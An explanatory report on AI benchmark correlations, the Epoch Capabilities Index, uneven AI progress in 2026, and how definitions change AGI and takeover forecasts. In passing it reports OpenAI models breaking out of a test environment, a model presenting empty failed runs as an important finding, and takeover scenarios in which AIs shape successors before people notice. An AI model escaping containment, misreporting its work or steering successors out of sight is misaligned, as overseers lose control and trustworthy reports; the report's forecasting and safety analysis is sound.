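The research organization Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If every benchmark had the same loading on a single common factor, a correlation of 0.73 would imply a loading of about 0.85.

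Part of the correlation between abilities comes from the models' ages. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Suppose two abilities are unrelated among models of the same age, but for each ability the standard deviation between ages is three times the standard deviation within an age. Their correlation across all models is then 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

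This shared rise is useful for predicting whether AI in general will be better at biology in three years. But a regulator can't use it to judge whether a new model that has just passed a hacking test is also unusually good at biology for its year, because the correlation comes from when the models were released.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a common factor in benchmark scores using principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums. The first sum, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, captured about half of it, and every benchmark had a positive weight. The second sum captured much less and was barely distinguishable from chance. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions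 of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

One number captures half of the variation in scores, which is a lot, but the other half leaves room for models to be much stronger in some abilities than in others. The analysis also estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which probably made the data look more regular than they were.

Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and Ilić found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to incomplete sets of tests. The analysis can't detect an ability that no test in the set requires.

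### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the common factor into a score. It combines 41 benchmarks using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. According to Epoch AI, the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers together from benchmark results alone, so a model gets a higher index by doing well on tests that other models find hard. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

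Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra's score at 166. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra 13 months later, so the score of its leading model rose by roughly 15 points a year.

The formula also shows that abilities can share a cause without arriving at the same time. Suppose two abilities depend only on $C_m$, but one has a difficulty of 160 and the other 190. At 15 points a year, AI would reach the second two years after the first. This would be the best case for a list of thresholds, because crossing the first threshold would give two years' warning of the second.

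How much warning people get also depends on the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the first ARC-AGI benchmark have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 15 points a year, that takes more than two years on WeirdML and about ten months on ARC-AGI. If a dangerous ability rose as steeply as ARC-AGI scores, annual tests could miss almost the whole rise.

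Leading general models differ little from one another on this scale. Lee reports that Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering, while Astra set a record in mathematics. Three points is about ten weeks of progress. Epoch AI warns that specialized models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own field, so a low score, like a low Legg-Hutter score, doesn't rule out danger from a narrow system.

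The larger omission is in the kinds of task tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks favour tasks that are precisely specified, short, cheap and easy to grade automatically. The common factor may therefore partly be skill at such tasks. Nobody has measured how strongly this factor contributes to deceiving a watchful opponent for months, or to running a power grid without people.

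### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's study of principal components offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together, and the scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each take separate work, and developers improve them all because customers want them all.

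Dangerous abilities would develop very differently in the two worlds. In the deep world, training a model to prove theorems would also make it a better strategist, whether or not anyone wanted that. In the contingent world, abilities that nobody trained for would lag behind. Hacking and persuasion would probably advance anyway because they have commercial uses. Developers would have no reason to fund training a model to keep secrets from them, because customers wouldn't pay for that ability.

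In AI's history, some abilities have arrived separately and others together. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialized programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts Claude's profile as weak evidence that progress in one ability need not bring progress in others, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

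A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and check whether scores on it followed the common factor. But outsiders don't know what developers have put into training. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, which makes AI look more jagged than it is.

### Proofs before judgement

The unevenness of AI in 2026 follows a pattern. The most spectacular results came where a computer could check the answer.

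On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Genewein and colleagues list other results from the same year, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

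Models improved as quickly at games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to discover the rules. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using software adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software, it scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. In six months, the best models also went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

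AI agents did much worse on work without an answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

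The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed ideas close to the human authors' own, then discarded them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had asked other AI systems for reviews, which identified many of the faults the human reviewers later raised, but they mostly responded by adding caveats.

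Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the cause is probably not specific to one model. But companies have released stronger models since.

Those stronger models still struggle with ordinary office work that requires judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own organization and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and the researchers would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, Astra designed an experiment that gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. Astra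 then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the employee standard.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making simple charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense for an employer deciding what to automate next, but a test that excludes the tasks AI has mastered will always show AI falling short.

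The gaps have also become harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that the result covers 35 major works without any major errors that Mollick could find. But the first version was joyless, though accurate, and the model didn't identify the problem until Mollick complained. Mollick concedes that it is sometimes hard to tell whether such a fault comes from the model's poor taste or the user's vague instructions.

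### Is the gap growing?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The studies above are good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing, because the research experiment the paper cites measured AI's performance at only one point in time.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, at least as well as a paid professional. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%. Some of the gain came from better software around the models.

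Percentages exaggerate the difference between the 13-point rise on open-ended work and the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because progress near 0% or 100% barely changes them. On the logistic scale that the Epoch index uses, going from 2.5% to 15.8% is as large a step as going from 50% to 88%. The rise on ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 70.3% with the standard software, is still more than two and a half times as large. The gap between these two tests therefore grew, but open-ended work was also improving quickly.

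If AI continues to learn first the skills that are easiest to check, it should cross the four thresholds at different times. An AI that tries to break into a computer finds out at once whether it has succeeded. An AI that designs a protein finds out only after a laboratory has made and tested it. A strategist may wait years to learn whether a plan was good, and by then luck will have affected the result. Running an economy without people involves thousands of jobs in which small mistakes may take months to appear.

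Events so far fit this order. OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and reached the company's highest level for cyberattack, while GPT-6.2's protein designs remain far short of mastery and self-sufficiency is further off still. A breakout is therefore weak evidence that AI is about to cross the other thresholds. They could still follow soon after a breakout if AI speeds up its own development. Much AI research, such as making a program run faster, is easy to check, but it is unclear how far such work can go without the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

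### Signs of general intelligence that machines have already met

Machines have often gone on to do a task that people had named as the mark of general intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

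Alan Turing's 1950 test was more general. As Aguilera Briones notes, Turing proposed it as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, which was too unclear to answer. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years, judges would guess wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time with minimal instructions.

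The first ARC-AGI test, which François Chollet published in 2019, used coloured-grid puzzles that people find easy and that a program can't solve by recalling its training data. GPT-4o scored about 5% on it in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 used a very large amount of computing power to score 87.5%, roughly the human level. Chollet's group then released ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3%, and later ARC-AGI-3.

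After each success, many people decided that the task had not required general intelligence after all. This can be a correct inference, although critics call it moving the goalposts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new machine is generally intelligent, and expects a generally intelligent machine to win at chess 90% of the time and any other machine 1% of the time. If the machine wins, they should raise their estimate to 91%. But if they then learn that a specialized search program wins just as often, a win no longer distinguishes the two kinds of machine, and their estimate should return to 10%.

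In the one-factor model, a loading is specific to a particular group of test-takers. Chess skill might be a fair sign of wider ability in people, who learn it with the same brain they use for everything else, but not in a machine built only to play chess. Any single ability on a list can likewise stop being a sign of wider ability once developers target it.

Raising the bar is evasion when someone counts every failure against a machine and dismisses every success, because no evidence could change their mind. An objection is easier to defend if it was made before the machine succeeded. In 1981, 44 years before Jones and Bergen's experiment, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible short conversation. It would pass Turing's test by looking up answers, without any intelligence. Hofstadter, by contrast, revised his view only after seeing the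 evidence, but he openly admitted in 1996 that he had been wrong to think chess required thought.

Chollet also set a rule in advance, writing in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Replacing a beaten test is therefore part of the procedure. Each version of ARC-AGI keeps its own number and its old scores, so o3's success on the first version stays on record. The rule's drawback is that one remaining human advantage is enough to withhold the label, even if AI is far ahead in everything else.

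Deep Blue could not play Go and AlphaGo could not hold a conversation, but in 2026 a single general model can write proofs, hack software, converse like a person and solve puzzles it has never seen. If a generally intelligent system were only twice as likely as a narrow one to pass each of five independent tests, passing all five would favour general intelligence by 32 to 1. These tests aren't independent, since most reward skill at short tasks with clear answers, so the true odds are lower. Even so, dismissing each success separately ignores the fact that one system achieved them all, which is itself evidence of general intelligence.

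## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

AI is gaining abilities unevenly, so two forecasters who agree about every trend will still give different dates if one is predicting when AI will write software and the other when it will run a power grid. Cotra argues that definitions matter more the sooner someone expects powerful AI. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in April 2026 that for people who expect it within a few years, changing the definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast, the date by which a forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone.

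Suppose a forecaster expects an easier milestone in $T$ years and a harder one $g$ years after that. The wait for the harder one is longer by a factor of

$$\frac{T+g}{T} = 1 + \frac{g}{T}$$

If the gap is three years, switching from the easier milestone to the harder one adds 10% to the wait for someone who expects the easier one in 30 years. The switch doubles the wait for someone who expects the easier one in three years, and triples it for someone who expects it in 18 months. Cotra's claim therefore holds whenever the gap between two definitions is at least as long as the wait for the easier milestone.

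She uses her own definition of fully automated AI research as an example. The leading company meets it if firing all its technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a threshold she calls "pretty arbitrary". Suppose that firing the staff today would slow progress by nearly 100%, and that this slowdown shrinks steadily to zero over three years. It would reach 50% after 18 months, 25% after 27 months and 10% after about 32 months. Using a 10% threshold instead of 50% would make the forecast time 80% longer.

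Cotra's published dates are similarly spread out. In April she expected AI to be barely adequate at AI research within about two years and to reach parity about two years later, so moving up one stage roughly doubles the wait. Lee's answers in their debate are even further apart. He would not be surprised by AI with the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he put self-sufficiency itself 50 years away.

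### Every task or every occupation

The best-known example of a definition changing forecasts comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

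*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND, compares the medians with those from the survey a year earlier.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two forecasts are 24 and 93 years from 2023, so a small change in wording nearly quadrupled the predicted wait. Definitions can evidently have a large effect on people who forecast distant dates, too.

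Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation of labour requires businesses to deploy AI, whereas doing every task requires only the capability. But the survey told respondents in both versions to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so this explanation works only if many of them ignored the instruction. They may have done so, because "full automation of labour" sounds like a change that has taken place in the economy.

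The question about occupations also asked respondents to date the automation of several particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they dated the automation of all of them. Thinking about surgery may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. An effect of that size would account for at most about a fifth of the 69-year gap, and nobody has established what accounts for the rest.

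Whatever the cause, the two medians can't both be good estimates of when machines will be able to do all human work. The direction of change is better evidence than either date, because both medians moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years, between the surveys.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still counted this as the most recent large survey, so its answers predate every 2025 and 2026 model discussed in this report. Newer evidence suggests that researchers underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The survey's medians are therefore probably too late, although 18 months is a short record for judging forecasts that extend over decades.

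### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), forecasts dates for a series of milestones leading from automated programming to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
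| Superhuman AI Researcher | it would rather rely on AIs alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first definition is Cotra's parity applied to programming, so an AI could meet it while people were still better at some important parts of the job. The second is harder to meet because it compares the AI with the best humans in the world. The last two are general and bring back the problem of testing "virtually all".

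*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive in three ways. One extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. This method needs a horizon at which programming counts as automated, and the update says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. The earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, cutting the requirement to a third brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

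The second method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and guesses how much it would earn once it had an Automated Coder. The third, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI. It assumes that the extra speed, the uplift minus one, keeps doubling at a constant rate. The wait in months is then

$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

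where $u$ is the uplift today, $U$ is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and $d$ is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for $u$, 20 for $U$ and 5 for $d$. The formula then gives 21 months, or about May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matters most.

| Estimate changed | Wait from August 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| $U$ is 32, the median in the project's full model | 25 months |
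| $d$ is 3.5, nearer to the trend in Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 months |
| $u$ is 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey | 13 months |
| $u$ is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 months |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. Uncertainty about how much AI helps programmers today shifts the date by more than two and a half years, so measuring that effect better would improve this forecast more than a more precise definition would.

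All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the numbers for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the numbers.

For the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the project simulates how much faster research would go once AIs did more of it. The forecasters have no past case to check this against, so they adjust the results by judgement. In each simulated future, Brendan Halstead caps the step at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal chances, to allow roughly for AI speeding up the design and production of chips. In a quarter of the futures he also sets a minimum of six months, in case the model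 has left out delays that more research labour could not remove.

In August, the first step still contributed the most uncertainty. Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which left a one-in-five chance that it was more than eight years away. He thought the second step was quite unlikely to take more than five years, because of automated chip production. The late dates for the first step are spread out partly because computing power and the number of human researchers should grow more slowly in later years, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader. If AI doesn't reach the milestone in the next few years, the remaining progress would therefore take longer.

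### How the project's dates moved in 2026

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| around January | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | not given here |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder got slightly earlier between April and August. The August date in the table is later because it is for a harder milestone, not because he became less bullish. Only the August and November dates can be compared directly, since both are for the Superhuman AI Researcher. His date for that milestone moved forward by about a year in less than three months.

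In August, the project also said that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. It admitted that it had not made this clear before. A forecast with that assumption should give an earlier date than one that allows for a slowdown, even if both forecasters expect the same technology.

A forecast's date also depends on which statistic is reported. Many readers took the title *AI 2027* to give its authors' median, the year by which they thought AGI was more likely than not. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Their medians come later because their forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

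The November change came mainly from METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the details: METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. That makes the pace due to AI

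$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

times the old one, which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. With METR's lowest figure, the result would be only 1.08. Most of the tests also had clear goals and checkable answers, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher would need the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods. Their full model, restricted to futures that matched a present speed-up of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation of AI research tasks gave late 2027, and extrapolating its staff's self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. These dates ranged from three to about twenty months away. The choice of method therefore changed the wait by a factor of six under the same definition, more than Cotra's doubling or tripling.

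The project's forecasters agree on 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, but their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65%. One of their main uncertainties is now how quickly automated research will lead to AI that can do everything else.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 are dating

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "timelines" can mean the time until any of at least six events: a particular AI capability, an effect on the physical world, a point of no return, AI research without humans in the loop, a visible takeover, or everyone's death. Forecasts published in November 2026 are about several of these events.

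Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gives two dates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), one for AI research and one for every field. His guest Ege Erdil gives a date for full automation and a separate probability for an intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is mostly concerned with takeover. His one-year estimates come from the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and his three-year estimate comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

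| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | full automation | median of 2040 |
| Erdil | an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
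| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | about a third within a year, if developers don't slow down |
| Christiano | AI takeover | about 10% within a year; near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps |

Patel calls the second milestone superintelligence, but it is close to the project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An AI could fulfil Patel's forecast for 2030 and still be far below Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence.

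Christiano's two estimates are also based on different conditions. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence is conditional on developers not slowing down, but his 10% risk of takeover includes the possibility that they do. He thinks the risk would be significantly more than 10% if they went ahead at full speed. If takeover happens only through superintelligence, his views therefore imply that superintelligence would bring a takeover more often than the 30% found by dividing the second estimate by the first.

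### Disagreement that remains when the definitions match

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Part of that 13-year difference might come from the definitions, since full automation includes physical work. When Patel asked both men about the same event, AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference.

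The difference is bigger than it looks when converted back into dates. In the discussion, Erdil put the chance of the event at 10 to 20% over the next three years. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the cumulative probability would reach 50% between about 2036 and 2046. His 2040 date for full automation is near the middle of that range, so matching the definitions may hardly change his forecast. The yearly chance probably won't stay constant, but most of the 13-year gap seems to reflect a real disagreement about AI.

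Its source is what researchers call a software-only singularity. Suppose an AI company has a fixed stock of chips. Better AIs find ways to get more research out of those chips, which produces still better AIs, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will more likely than not bring a great acceleration. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence to be confident that it would continue for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle this, because both men could accept every milestone in the project's chain and still disagree about how soon one would follow another.

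Which of two forecasters is more bullish can depend on the milestone. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader gave an earlier date than Lifland for the Automated Coder but a later one for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. They expected programming to be easier to automate and the rest to take longer.

Some forecasts are closer than their headlines suggest. Christiano's one-in-three probability of superintelligence within a year is just below the project's lowest estimate for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, even though his milestone is harder. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the project calls it "likely". These differences are modest, although the press presents these forecasters as either rivals or in full agreement. But Sarma and colleagues conclude from a wider review that people with similar training, in the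 same organization and with the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

### Resolution criteria

Forecasting sites and prediction markets have to write a definition that someone can apply, because participants gain or lose points or money when a question closes. These resolution criteria specify what has to happen, by when, and which evidence counts. Metaculus, for example, asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system must:

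- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

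This task-list definition requires a system to meet all four criteria. The question could resolve "yes" without the intended event if a developer gave an ordinary chatbot extra training on the 1984 video game. That system would meet all four criteria but might still be unable to learn an unfamiliar office job. The question could also stay open after the intended event, because the Loebner contest no longer runs and a company with a very general AI may not want to spend money on the game.

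A forecast on such a question therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's weak and strong versions of AGI have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. This is strong evidence that forecasters expect AI to pass those tests soon, but weaker evidence about general ability.

Forecasts without criteria have the opposite problem, since people can argue afterwards about whether they came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to state Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" precisely enough for events to prove it right or wrong. The essay gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a better definition and earlier milestones would have helped, and it considers the prediction unlikely to come true. The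 deadline is weeks or months away. Without agreed criteria, a supporter could cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, and a critic could cite the office work that Epoch AI's researchers would have sent back.

### Choosing a milestone for a decision

The right milestone to forecast depends on what someone would do differently if they knew its date. A government planning retraining or new taxes needs to know when businesses will use AI in place of workers, which may be years after AI could do the work. A company that wants to stop rivals from stealing its training methods needs to know when AI research will be automated, because from then on a rival could use stolen methods to advance much faster. Legislators who want to limit AI development need to know when the point of no return will come, after which new limits would have no effect.

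Sarma and colleagues make a related recommendation to tie safety measures to what AI can do and workforce policy to changes in the labour market. They also suggest deciding in advance which events should make planners abandon the assumption that AGI is far off. Two of their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

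Both triggers need definitions of their own. The first has arguably happened, because AI has already done many months of software work where it could easily check the results, though not for projects that need much judgement. For the second, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% six months earlier. That share could be much lower under a stricter definition of "leads".

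A useful date must also leave time to act. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI companies would need at least some months, and possibly six to twelve, to fix their security. If the work takes a year and there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, a company that starts today still has a one-in-three chance of finishing too late, and a company that waits for proof of superintelligence is certain to.

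A median is a poor deadline for precautions for the same reason. If the chance of a dangerous event is the same every year and the median is 2040, the event has a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2028. A government willing to tolerate a 10% risk would need its precautions in place by then, about eleven years before the median, so the early part of a forecast matters more to that government than the middle.

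The danger may also come before AI meets any definition of superintelligence. Christiano expects that developers would probably lose control "at some point during that process" of rapid improvement. AIs that already did most of the research could shape their successors, and people might not notice until the successors were too capable to correct. Mowshowitz similarly separates the point of no return from a visible takeover, which could follow much later.

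If developers built a superintelligence and kept it under control, the danger might come years later or never. But anyone who uses the arrival of superintelligence as the deadline for safeguards is assuming that AI will stay controllable until then.
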